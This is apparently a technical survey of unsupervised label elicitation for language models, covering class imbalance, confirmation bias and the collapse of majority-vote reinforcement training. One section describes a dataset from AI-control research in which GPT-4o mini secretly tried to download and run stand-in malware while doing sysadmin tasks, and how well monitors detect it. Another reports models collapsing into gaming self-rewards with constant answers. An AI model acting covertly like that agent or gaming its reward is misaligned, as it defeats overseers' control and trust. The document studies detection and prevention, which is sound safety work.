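A labeling search estimates the class proportions from the same labels it is changing. Suppose the evidence favors "False" by 7.4 to 1 for half the minority examples and by 15 to 1 for the other half. When the class proportions favor "True" by 9 to 1, only the weaker half flips. But the labels are then 95 percent "True", so the odds rise to 19 to 1 and the stronger half flips too. If the proportions were known and held fixed at their true values, the stronger half would stay labeled "False".

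ICM's acceptance test may add its own bias, because it penalizes surprising labels. In the 90:10 dataset with J = 1, the correct labeling is still a fixed point. If the labels so far are all correct, adding another correct "True" lowers mutual predictability by about 0.03, while adding a correct "False" lowers it by about 0.45. With α at 50 and the temperature at its starting value of 10, the search accepts about 85 percent of the new "True" labels but only 10 percent of the new "False" ones. The labeled set would then be more lopsided than the dataset, even though every label in it was correct.

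Real language models also follow the label proportions in their prompts, though studies disagree on how steadily they do so. *BiasICL* (2025) varied the share of positive examples in prompts that asked models to detect cancer in skin images or a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The models' share of positive answers mostly rose almost linearly, much as the term J·m implies. *Beyond Performance* (2024), which tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on two-label tasks, found little extra bias until one label had only one example in the prompt or none. Random sampling can easily leave a rare class with so few examples. If 1 percent of a dataset is malicious, a prompt with eight random examples contains no malicious one 92 percent of the time.

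### Why accuracy hides the loss

Suppose 100 of 10,000 command sequences are malicious. A detector that calls every sequence safe is 99 percent accurate but catches none of the malicious ones. Another detector catches 80 of the 100 but also flags 3 percent of the safe sequences, which is 297 false alarms. The second detector is the only one worth running, even though its accuracy is lower, at 96.8 percent.

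Recall, the share of malicious sequences that a detector catches, is zero for the first detector and 80 percent for the second. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of safe and malicious sequences that a detector gets right, and it is 50 percent for the first detector and 88.5 percent for the second. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to test whether models can spot faulty steps in a chain of reasoning, because between 66 and 95 percent of the steps in its example sets are correct and a model that approves everything can look accurate.

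AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't depend on how common malicious sequences are or on the detector's cutoff. This makes it a fair measure of how well a detector separates the classes, but it can miss a collapse in the labels. In the coupling model with J = 1.3, the "All True" labeling gives true examples a 0.990 probability of "True" and false ones 0.646. Ranking the examples by these probabilities separates them perfectly, for an AUROC of 1, even though every false example is labeled "True". The ranking is lost if only the labels are kept, as when ICM turns them into fine-tuning data. A test for drift therefore needs recall on the labels as well as AUROC on the scores.

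### An entropy bonus pushes the wrong way

Gadetsky and colleagues use an entropy bonus to discourage constant labels. The bonus is highest for an even split, so on unbalanced data it penalizes the correct labeling. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a 99:1 split has 0.056. With a weight of 10, the bonus for correctly labeling a 99:1 dataset is about 6.4 points lower than the bonus for an even split.

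The rest of the objective can't make up the difference, because it never exceeds zero. Even if the correct labels were perfectly predictable, their total would be 0.56. A balanced labeling no more predictable than coin flips would get 6.93 − 0.69 = 6.24. Such a labeling scores higher than perfectly predictable correct labels whenever the majority class exceeds about 68 percent. In practice the search would probably find a more predictable labeling than coin flips, such as one based on another feature that happens to divide the data in half.

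Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, found this problem in image models that learn without labels. Several methods for training such models include a term that keeps the model from giving every image the same representation, and one of these methods, MSN, uses an entropy bonus of the same form. They proved that these terms favor features that sort images into groups of about equal size. When they trained models on batches drawn from only a few kinds of image, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, dropped by 17.7 points for MSN and 11.2 for another method, SimCLR. Two methods without such a term lost less than a point.

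The proposed remedy replaces the even split with a target closer to the real distribution. For two labels, the penalty can be the KL divergence between the labels' split and the target. If the target matches the true split of 99:1, the correct labeling incurs no penalty. Even a poor guess helps, since a target of 95:5 with the same weight of 10 would reduce the correct labeling's penalty to 0.25, from 6.4 under the even split. However, protection against a constant labeling also weakens. With a 99:1 target, the penalty for labeling everything "Safe" is only 0.10, which a small gain in predictability could outweigh.

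### How Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced data

Canavan and colleagues built datasets with three complications that real tasks are likely to have and the usual benchmarks lack: unbalanced labels, features more striking than the truth, and questions without a definite answer.

In all the team's experiments, each method gets a Llama 3.1 model, unlabeled examples of the task, and labeled examples of a much easier task, but no information about the proportion of correct labels. They then test it on separate examples whose answers they know. They use the 8-billion-parameter model for the unbalanced math problems, and both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models for the computer commands.

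| Method | How it works | Correct labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Asks about each example on its own | None |
| Random few-shot prompt | Shows examples with random labels first | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Shows examples that the model labeled in an earlier round | None |
| Golden few-shot prompt | Shows examples with golden labels | The task's own |
| Random probe | Scores activations along a random direction | None |
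| CCS probe | Looks for a direction that gives "Yes" and "No" versions opposite, confident scores | None |
| PCA probe | Uses the direction in which the gap between "Yes" and "No" versions varies most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns a direction from statements about which of two numbers is larger | The easy task's |
| Supervised probe | Learns a direction from golden labels | The task's own |

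The methods that use golden labels show the best result one could hope for. Hybrid methods included a probe trained on both the CCS objective and the easy labels, and weighted combinations of 128 or 256 probes. Prompting methods score an example by the difference between the log probabilities of a positive and a negative answer. The evaluation of unsupervised probes follows Burns and colleagues in using whichever end of the direction scored better, an advantage that is unavailable on a task without known answers.

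The comparison uses bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that the two produce similarly accurate labels and that bootstrapped prompting needs much less compute. It also leaves out fine-tuning. The experiments therefore show how well these methods rank examples after seeing unbalanced data, but give only indirect evidence of what would happen to ICM's labels.

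### Math solutions, from all wrong to all right

CCS is likely to have trouble with unbalanced data because it subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, before it looks for a direction. Suppose the activations contain a number that is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" version has −1 and every "No" version has +1. Subtracting each group's average then leaves zero everywhere, so the probe has no information about truth to find. The same thing happens if every solution is right.

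The GSM8K experiment confirmed only half of this prediction. Training on only correct solutions hurt CCS, but training on only incorrect ones did not. Canavan and colleagues found the same pattern for the PCA probe.

One possible explanation is that wrong solutions vary more than correct ones because they can be wrong to different degrees. A solution with a small slip in its last line is closer to correct than one that misreads the question, so the number in the example above would take a range of values instead of always being −1. Subtracting the average would then leave the differences between bad and less bad solutions, which might point in the same direction as the difference between wrong and right. If this explanation is correct, the result depends on how the wrong solutions were produced and may not carry over to other tasks.

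AUROC also misses part of the damage because it measures only how the scores are ranked. Subtracting the averages shifts every score by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but changes which scores fall above zero. In a training set that is 99 percent correct, the average score is close to the typical score of a correct solution, so with some noise in the scores, a cutoff at zero would reject nearly half the correct solutions. In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues make the related point that this kind of normalization makes it hard for a classifier to answer "no" to most questions. CCS's assumption that the classes are balanced thus produces the opposite error from drift, assigning far too many labels to the rare class.

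### Finding malicious commands

The other dataset is closer to a real safety application. In earlier research on controlling AI agents, GPT-4o mini carried out system administration tasks, sometimes honestly and sometimes while secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues took sequences of ten commands from these runs. In each malicious sequence, the attack succeeds at the tenth command. The dataset has 3,438 sequences across 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for every malicious one. No task appears in both the training and test sets. They then varied the training set so that 50, 99 or 100 percent of its sequences were safe.

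With 99 or 100 percent safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe got an AUROC above 0.75. It avoids the imbalance because it is trained on comparisons of numbers instead of the unbalanced data, but it works only if the model represents truth similarly in arithmetic and computer security. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, where CCS trained on a balanced set could reach 0.75.

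Imbalance explains only part of these low figures. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that performance was already low with balanced data, which they attribute to distracting features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences are about equally long, so a probe that picked up length would score near 0.5. The task could also be artificially easy, because a weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58 percent of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore do better than chance just by recognizing the weaker model's style.

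A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 is of limited use when malicious sequences are rare. Suppose the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector flags 5 percent of the safe sequences. It would catch about a quarter of the malicious ones. If 1 percent of all sequences are malicious, only about one in 21 flagged sequences would be malicious. With an AUROC of 0.87, the detector would catch nearly half of the malicious sequences, and about one in 11 flagged sequences would be malicious.

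### Remedies from semi-supervised learning

Canavan and colleagues know of no earlier work on class imbalance in the unsupervised steering of language models. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2020 in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. As in self-training, the model learns partly from its own predicted labels, called pseudo-labels.

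Pseudo-labels tend to exaggerate an imbalance in the true labels. In *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) removed photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, until the largest class was 150 times the size of the smallest. In the pseudo-labels from MixMatch, a popular method, the ratio was 1,046 to 1. On the rare classes, several pseudo-labeling methods did worse than a model trained without the unlabeled photos.

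The most direct correction is distribution alignment, which rescales the predictions to match known class proportions. Suppose 1 percent of command sequences are malicious but a model's average probability for "Malicious" is only 0.2 percent. Alignment multiplies each probability of "Malicious" by five and each probability of "Safe" by slightly less than one, then rescales the two so that they add to one. A sequence with a 20 percent probability of "Malicious" ends at 56 percent, so its label changes from "Safe" to "Malicious". DARP, a method by Kim and colleagues, looks for the smallest overall change to the pseudo-labels that makes the class totals match exactly.

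Resampling instead changes which pseudo-labels the model trains on. *CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) found that a model trained on an unbalanced set of photos recognized only 8.4 percent of those in the rarest class, but was right 97.7 percent of the time when it assigned a photo to that class. The method therefore keeps every pseudo-label for the rarest class and only about a fifth of those for the most common one, then trains again. In one run, a version that also applies gradually stronger distribution alignment raised recall on the rarest class from 7.2 to 70.8 percent, while recall on the most common class fell from 98.7 to 93.8 percent. When the resampling was too strong, it reversed the bias. The rarest class kept improving, but seven of the other nine got much worse and average accuracy fell by 3 points.

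In *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) add a penalty when the average prediction in a batch departs from the expected class proportions. They report that the methods of Kim, Wei and their colleagues still predict the most common class too often. The penalty helps most when labels are scarce.

All of these methods need the class proportions in advance or must estimate them from labeled examples. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), avoids this by keeping a running average of the model's own predictions and lowering each class's score according to how often the model has been predicting it. *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) still builds on this approach.

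The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set after training on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1. Every remedy is an addition to the same base method, FixMatch. The starting figures differ because the experiments used different amounts of labeled data.

| Remedy | Before | After | Needs class proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution alignment | 67.3% | 69.7% | Yes |
| Resampling | 67.3% | 74.8% | Yes |
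| Resampling with gradual alignment | 67.3% | 78.1% | Yes |
| Smallest change to match proportions (DARP) | 71.5% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Penalty on batch proportions | 71.1% | 72.8% | Yes |
| Debiased pseudo-labels | 67.3% | 79.2% | No |

Assuming the wrong class proportions can make a model less accurate than training on the labeled data alone. Kim and colleagues also tested a case where the labeled photos were unbalanced by 100 to 1 but the unlabeled ones were balanced. A method that assumed the same proportions for both reached 48.3 percent accuracy, compared with 58.8 percent for a model trained only on the labeled photos. With estimated proportions, the method reached 85.0 percent, and DARP reached 89.7 percent.

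They estimated the proportions by counting the model's predictions and correcting for its error rates. With two classes, if a detector flags a share f of all examples, a share r of the malicious ones (its recall), and a share a of the safe ones, the true share of malicious examples is (f − a)/(r − a). The detector with 80 percent recall and 3 percent false alarms flags 3.77 percent of the sequences, so the formula gives the correct share of 1 percent. But if someone had measured its false alarm rate as 2.5 percent, the estimate would be 1.6 percent. For rare classes, the estimate requires very accurate error rates, and measuring those requires labels that people can trust.

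Debiasing that doesn't use class proportions therefore looks like the best fit for unsupervised elicitation. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments used no human labels. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified ImageNet photos with 59.6 percent accuracy. The photos were balanced across classes, but CLIP's predictions were skewed, with one class getting about three times its real share. Training a model on CLIP's confident labels without debiasing lowered accuracy to 55.7 percent, while training with debiasing raised it to 68.3 percent.

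Those photos and the test sets in the table were balanced, so favoring neglected classes was bound to help. But a class's running average is low whether the model overlooks the class or the class really is rare. With the strength Wang and colleagues used, a class that gets 1 percent of the predictions has its odds multiplied by about ten. In a dataset where 1 percent of the sequences are malicious, this would flag every sequence with more than a 9 percent chance of being malicious, even if the model's original probabilities were accurate. That may be worthwhile for a security team that can check the flags, but it is a poor way to produce training labels.

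Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, to produce rough labels and then resampling the data to balance them. A version of this worked for Wei and colleagues because their pseudo-labels for the rare class were nearly always right. But with the detector above, only 80 of 377 flagged sequences are malicious, so almost four in five of the "malicious" examples in a rebalanced training set would be safe.

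Another way to avoid the imbalance is to ask which of two sequences is more suspicious. As with Alpaca, half the labels are then "True" whatever the proportion of malicious sequences. But if only 1 percent of sequences are malicious, 98 percent of random pairs contain two safe ones, and the question has no correct answer for those pairs.

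## Confirmation bias in repeated self-training

Self-training can fail on balanced data too, because a model that learns from its own labels also learns its own mistakes. If it labels a photo of a cat "dog" and then trains on that label, it becomes more confident that the photo shows a dog and will probably repeat the error in the next round. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Yet self-training often produces a model more accurate than the labels it trained on. Whether a round corrects errors or reinforces them depends largely on how the errors are spread across the data.

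### From early self-training to pseudo-labels

In 1995 David Yarowsky used self-training to work out which meaning an ambiguous word had in a sentence. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training, which uses two descriptions of each example. For instance, the words on a web page and the links leading to it can each reveal its topic, so a classifier trained on one can supply labels for a classifier trained on the other. The original analysis assumed that the two descriptions are independent given the true topic. Under that assumption, one classifier's mistakes act like random noise in the other's training labels, which limits confirmation bias.

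Dong-Hyun Lee applied self-training to deep networks in 2013. After some initial training, his method fine-tunes a network on pseudo-labels, where the pseudo-label for each unlabeled example is the class to which the network assigns the highest probability.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the damage this feedback can do. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos with 100 classes, with labels for only some of the photos. After a warm-up on the labeled photos, the network's predictions from each pass through the data became the labels for the next pass. The table gives the share of photos the network misclassified.

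| Remedy | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 labeled photos per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

Plain pseudo-labeling worked fairly well on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, but with 500 the network misclassified more than half the photos. A network trained on the 500 labels alone, in a slightly different setup, misclassified about 44 percent, so the pseudo-labels apparently increased the error. The network trained with pseudo-labels also became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on.

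Setting a minimum number of labeled photos per batch helps because, with 500 labels, only about one photo in each batch of 100 would otherwise have a label from a person. Mixup blends pairs of photos and their labels, so the network might see an image that is 70 percent cat and 30 percent truck, with a label in the same proportions. This discourages extreme confidence, which makes the next round of pseudo-labels less extreme too.

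Arazo and colleagues also needed a penalty to stop the network from putting every photo in one class. The penalty compares the average prediction with an even split, while another term pushes the network to be confident about each photo. With a strong confidence term and a weak penalty, the error rate with 500 labels reached 84.0 percent, close to the 90 percent expected if every photo were put in the same one of the ten classes. With a strong penalty, it was 23.4 percent. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so an even split was the right target for that dataset.

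*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that extra pseudo-labels obtained by clustering the data help more when they are added early in training, before the network has learned from many wrong ones.

### When self-training corrects errors

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that self-training can correct errors if the examples of each class are well connected. They call two examples neighbors if small permitted changes, such as cropping a photo or shifting its colors, can make them nearly the same. Their main condition, expansion, is that any small group of examples from a class has a neighborhood several times its own size within that class. In symbols, for every set S that makes up at most a share a of class i,

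Pᵢ(N(S)) ≥ min(c·Pᵢ(S), 1)

Here Pᵢ(S) is the share of the class that lies in S, N(S) is the neighborhood of S, and c is the expansion factor, which must be greater than 1. If c is 6, any group that makes up 5 percent of the class has a neighborhood that covers at least 30 percent of the class.

Suppose a network has mislabeled 5 percent of the cat photos as dogs and labeled all the other cats correctly. The mislabeled photos then have at least five times as many correctly labeled neighbors. A new network is trained to match these labels and to give neighbors the same label, but it can't fully do both. Relabeling the small wrong group as cats contradicts fewer of the first network's labels than relabeling all its neighbors as dogs, so the new network corrects the error.

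The proof also needs the classes to be well separated. Let μ be the share of examples that a permitted change could turn into a different class, and let e be the error rate of the pseudo-labels. The new network's error rate is then at most

2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1)

where c is now either the expansion factor or one divided by the highest error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. If 10 percent of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, the expansion factor is 6 and μ is 0.1 percent, the bound is about 4.2 percent. If c is 3, the first term equals e and the bound promises no improvement. The theorem therefore requires c to be above 3, which also means that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class can be wrong.

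Correcting pseudo-label errors depends on training the network to give neighboring examples the same label. A network trained on pseudo-labels alone can fit them perfectly by copying every mistake. Even when neighbors must agree, errors survive if they form their own cluster. For example, a language model that has learned a popular medical myth will probably label it "True" in every wording. The neighbors of one mislabeled statement are then mostly mislabeled too, so making them agree preserves the error.

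Separation is also harder to achieve with text than with photos. Cropping a photo of a cat rarely changes its correct label, but changing one digit in a math solution or adding "not" to a claim can reverse it. Paraphrases are safer to use as neighbors than small edits because they are less likely to change the label.

The theorem covers the best solution to a single round of training, so it doesn't establish that further rounds keep helping. *Self-Training*, a 2022 survey, describes another guarantee, which applies to simpler linear models and depends on assumptions about the classifier's starting point. Wei, Shen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem that uses no labels. It requires the network to assign each class a minimum share of the examples, which rules out giving every example the same label. This version recovers the classes but may swap their names, so the labeling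 can still be inverted.

### Bootstrapping a language model's labels

Bootstrapping a language model doesn't involve an explicit rule about neighbors, but it can still improve the labels. Shrivastava and colleagues identified five components of ICM that might explain its accuracy:

1. few-shot prompts with random labels, which show the model the format and the kind of task
2. bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back as examples
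3. a preference for confident predictions
4. logical consistency
5. mutual predictability

They built simple methods from the first four and left out mutual predictability.

Two examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many golden labels in the prompt, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on labels produced this way closed 62 to 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model's accuracy within a point of its accuracy with golden examples. On GSM8K, the model reached only about 61 percent accuracy with random labels, compared with about 68 percent with golden ones. On the author-gender task, accuracy was lower with random labels than with no examples.

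Bootstrapping closed much of what remained. The model first labels some examples zero-shot, then labels a second set using prompts that each contain eight examples from the first. The final prompts each contain 128 labeled examples from the second set. With contradictions repaired after each round, this method closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap for prompting and 91 to 99 percent for fine-tuning. More rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points.

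Fabien Roger, who worked on these experiments, became more skeptical that mutual predictability is why ICM works. In a related test that supports his doubt, a probe that looked for mutually predictable labels in a model's activations did only about as well as CCS, possibly because both methods mainly push examples away from the boundary between true and false.

However, he and his coauthors point out that bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability without calculating it, since the model chooses each new label based on the existing ones. This could explain the gains from bootstrapping, but not those from random labels, which carry no information about one another. The experiments therefore show that a method can work without ICM's compute-intensive score and acceptance test, but not that agreement among the labels is unimportant.

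For fine-tuning, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, labels the next 512 with its updated weights, and continues for three passes through the data. This worked well with about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, most of the simple methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50 to 55 percent accuracy within one or two passes. One pass through 30,000 examples takes about 59 rounds of labeling, compared with four for 2,000, so early errors have many more chances to affect later labels.

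Generating all the labels once, before any training, prevented the collapse, which suggests that feedback caused it. On the small training sets, however, zero-shot labels with their contradictions repaired worked significantly worse when the model couldn't update them during training. Feedback improved the labels over a few rounds but apparently ruined them over many.

ICM also lost good labels when Shrivastava and colleagues reran it with the published code, after confirming the settings with Wen's team. Its labels collapsed on Alpaca, and its label accuracy on author gender rose to about 65 percent, then drifted down to about 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The published prompts also end in a stray space, which makes Llama models predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the simpler methods, but it is unknown whether the space contributed to ICM's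 collapse.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can repeat this feedback hundreds of times. In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every response that gives it. The most common answer is right more often than a single answer, so this can raise accuracy without any labels, but it also rewards wrong responses whenever the most common answer is wrong.

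Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, and other answers 15 percent of the time. The usual training objective favors high-reward answers but penalizes KL divergence from a reference model. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/τ) and rescales, where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for the most common answer, 0 for the others, and τ = 2, each round multiplies the most common answer's weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, before rescaling. The table shows four rounds, each using the previous round's result as its reference.

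| Round | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 1 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 69% | 8% |
| 3 | 16% | 79% | 6% |
| 4 | 10% | 86% | 4% |

If the right answer had started at 45 percent and the wrong one at 40, the right one would have reached 86 percent instead. Average accuracy on a dataset can therefore rise while the model gets worse on many of the questions. If the most likely answer is right on 60 of 100 such questions, average accuracy climbs from 43 to about 56 percent in four rounds, even though the right answer becomes less and less likely on the other 40. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 paper, proves that continued training of this kind drives the probability of the most likely answer to one, whether or not that answer is right.

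Taking more votes doesn't help on such a question. With 32 samples, the right answer in the example would still win the vote by luck about a third of the time, but with 1,000 samples it would win only about 4 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by luck in sampling from errors caused by a majority that is wrong to begin with. More samples remove the first kind but can't correct the second, and in general the votes don't reveal which majorities are wrong.

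The method can nevertheless work very well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on majority votes over 32 answers per problem. On three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on, its accuracy peaked at about double what it had been before training. For two of the three training sets, this peak matched that of a model trained on golden answers.

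On DAPO, the third and largest set with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training on golden answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when training went beyond two passes. When the collapse happened, the reward jumped and the model's outputs suddenly moved far from those of the original model. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

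This is another constant labeling. Giving every problem the same answer is an easy way to reach perfect agreement, even though the reward compares only answers to the same problem. The penalty for moving away from the original model had a strength of 0.001, which was too weak to prevent this. In the formula above, that strength would multiply the weight of a rewarded answer by e^1000.

*Co-rewarding*, a 2025 paper on more stable self-rewards, describes a milder collapse, in which the model puts a wrong but consistent answer in the final answer box while its reasoning stays mostly orderly. The model's performance on other tasks, such as coding, barely changed. Rewarding a model for its own confidence did broader damage, because the model ended up using only a small set of words. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, an April 2026 paper, found that of the combinations of model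 and subject it tested, only the best-known success, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a model's answers can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. They trained a small Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult high school math competition, and tested it on the same problems. The share of its answers that matched the majority rose steadily toward 100 percent, while its accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero. On math questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, majority-vote training cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 percent, but a 7-billion-parameter version improved from 72.4 to 76.1 percent.

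### Why wrong votes can partly cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that training on majority votes sometimes turns a wrong majority into a right one, so it does more than strengthen each problem's original majority. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on separate problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions. Of the 66 hardest-level problems where the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

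The proposed explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every problem. Each update combines contributions from a whole batch, and a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answers to that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made the right answer more likely on 82 percent of them.

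What matters is whether the wrong labels push the weights in a common direction. Unrelated pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the batch size, while pushes in a shared direction grow in proportion to it. Suppose a share ε of the B problems in a batch have wrong labels, and the errors are typically as large as the correct contributions. The part of the update that points away from the correct direction, relative to the size of the correct update, is then R, where

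R² = ε(1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

ρ measures how well the correct contributions align with one another, and ρₑ does the same for the errors. With 30 percent wrong labels, 256 problems, ρ = 0.02 and unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0), R is about 0.22, which turns the update by roughly 13 degrees. Larger batches reduce R toward zero. If the errors align as well as the correct contributions, R is 0.35 and never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

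In measurements on five models, the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. After correcting for sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues could not distinguish the average direction of majority-vote updates from that of updates based on golden answers. They also flipped about 20 percent of the golden rewards. Flipping them at random left the direction unchanged, but choosing them by response length lowered the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

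Training on majority votes still raised accuracy less than training on golden answers. After 20 updates, the accuracy of a 64-answer majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority-vote training and to 84.5 percent with golden answers.

The conditions in these experiments differ enough to account for much of the disagreement about whether errors cancel.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Shafayat and colleagues (DAPO) | Wang, Wang and colleagues (AIME 2025) |
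|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per update | 256 | 16 | 24 |
| Problems available | About 29,000 | 17,398 | 30 |
| Length of training | 20 updates | Peak at 400 to 600 updates, then collapse | Up to 240 passes |

First, the errors can cancel only against a correct signal. Wilson and colleagues' comparison excludes problems on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong (92 of the 256 in their main batch), because golden answers produce no update there. Majority votes can still change the weights when every answer is wrong, as was the case for the small Qwen model on nearly all the AIME problems.

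Batch size also matters. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared correct direction begins to dominate at around 37 to 50 problems per update, more than either of the collapsing runs used. Repeating the same problems also gives errors on them more chances to build up, but repetition alone can't explain the AIME result, because *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a March 2026 paper, reports that small datasets prevent collapse. The model's very low initial accuracy may be the more important difference.

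Errors that are unrelated at first may become related later. Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulated across updates slightly faster than unrelated errors would. If a model starts giving the same answer to many problems, its wrong labels share a direction almost by definition. That would explain how training can end in collapse even when early updates are nearly correct. They haven't tested this, because their analysis stops at 20 updates. The randomness of the model's outputs had begun to rise sharply after 15 updates.

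### Stopping, filtering and checking

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, which lets them keep the version of the model with peak accuracy. Without such a set, a sudden jump in the reward or in the distance from the original model could serve as a warning. This check would have caught the collapse on DAPO but probably not the one on AIME, where agreement rose gradually, as it also does in successful training. For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training instead of at its best point, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not credit ICM with its temporary peak.

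Confidence filters keep only the model's most confident labels. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" ones out of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but over several rounds it was little better than ordinary bootstrapping. The majority-vote example suggests why a filter can become less effective. A cutoff of 50 percent would exclude the wrong answer at its initial probability of 45 percent, but would admit it after one round of training. *Combating Confirmation Bias*, a 2023 paper on matching entries across databases, lists related remedies from image classification, including changing the cutoff during training and restarting the network from scratch after each round.

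A gentler approach is to learn less from narrow majorities. Wang, Wang and colleagues give more weight to comparisons that the model already gets "right" by its own votes, which makes the update smaller. On the MMLU-Pro questions where ordinary majority-vote training cut accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 percent, their full method raised it to 45.3 percent. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests, but still collapsed on AIME 2025 with two of the five models. The method can protect against close votes, but it treats a wrong answer with a large majority as just as reliable as a right one.

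Outside verification adds evidence that doesn't come from the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) has a language model translate each solution into a short Python program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes, typically five instead of one. In the earlier example, suppose half of the right solutions pass this check but only a tenth of those with the common wrong answer do. The right answer's weighted vote is then 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 and the wrong answer's is 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63, so the right answer wins.

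This method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Liao and colleagues tested, although many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent. The effect was much larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1 to 48.6 percent, while adding a program that checks logical constraints raised it to 78.5 percent.

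The verifier makes mistakes. One that Liao and colleagues measured was right about 73 percent of the time. Giving extra votes to the solutions it approved worked more reliably than counting only those solutions. A very weak verifier made the labels less stable than plain voting did. Because the program follows the solution's steps, it is best at catching arithmetic errors. If those steps are based on a misreading of the problem, the program may repeat the misreading and approve the wrong answer.

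## Labels that follow a salient feature instead of the truth

Self-training does the most damage when a model's errors share a pattern. In the extreme case, every label follows a single pattern unrelated to the question. A search meant to separate true statements from false ones might separate left-wing statements from right-wing ones instead. The labels would be balanced, stable and easy to predict from one another, but about half of them would be wrong.

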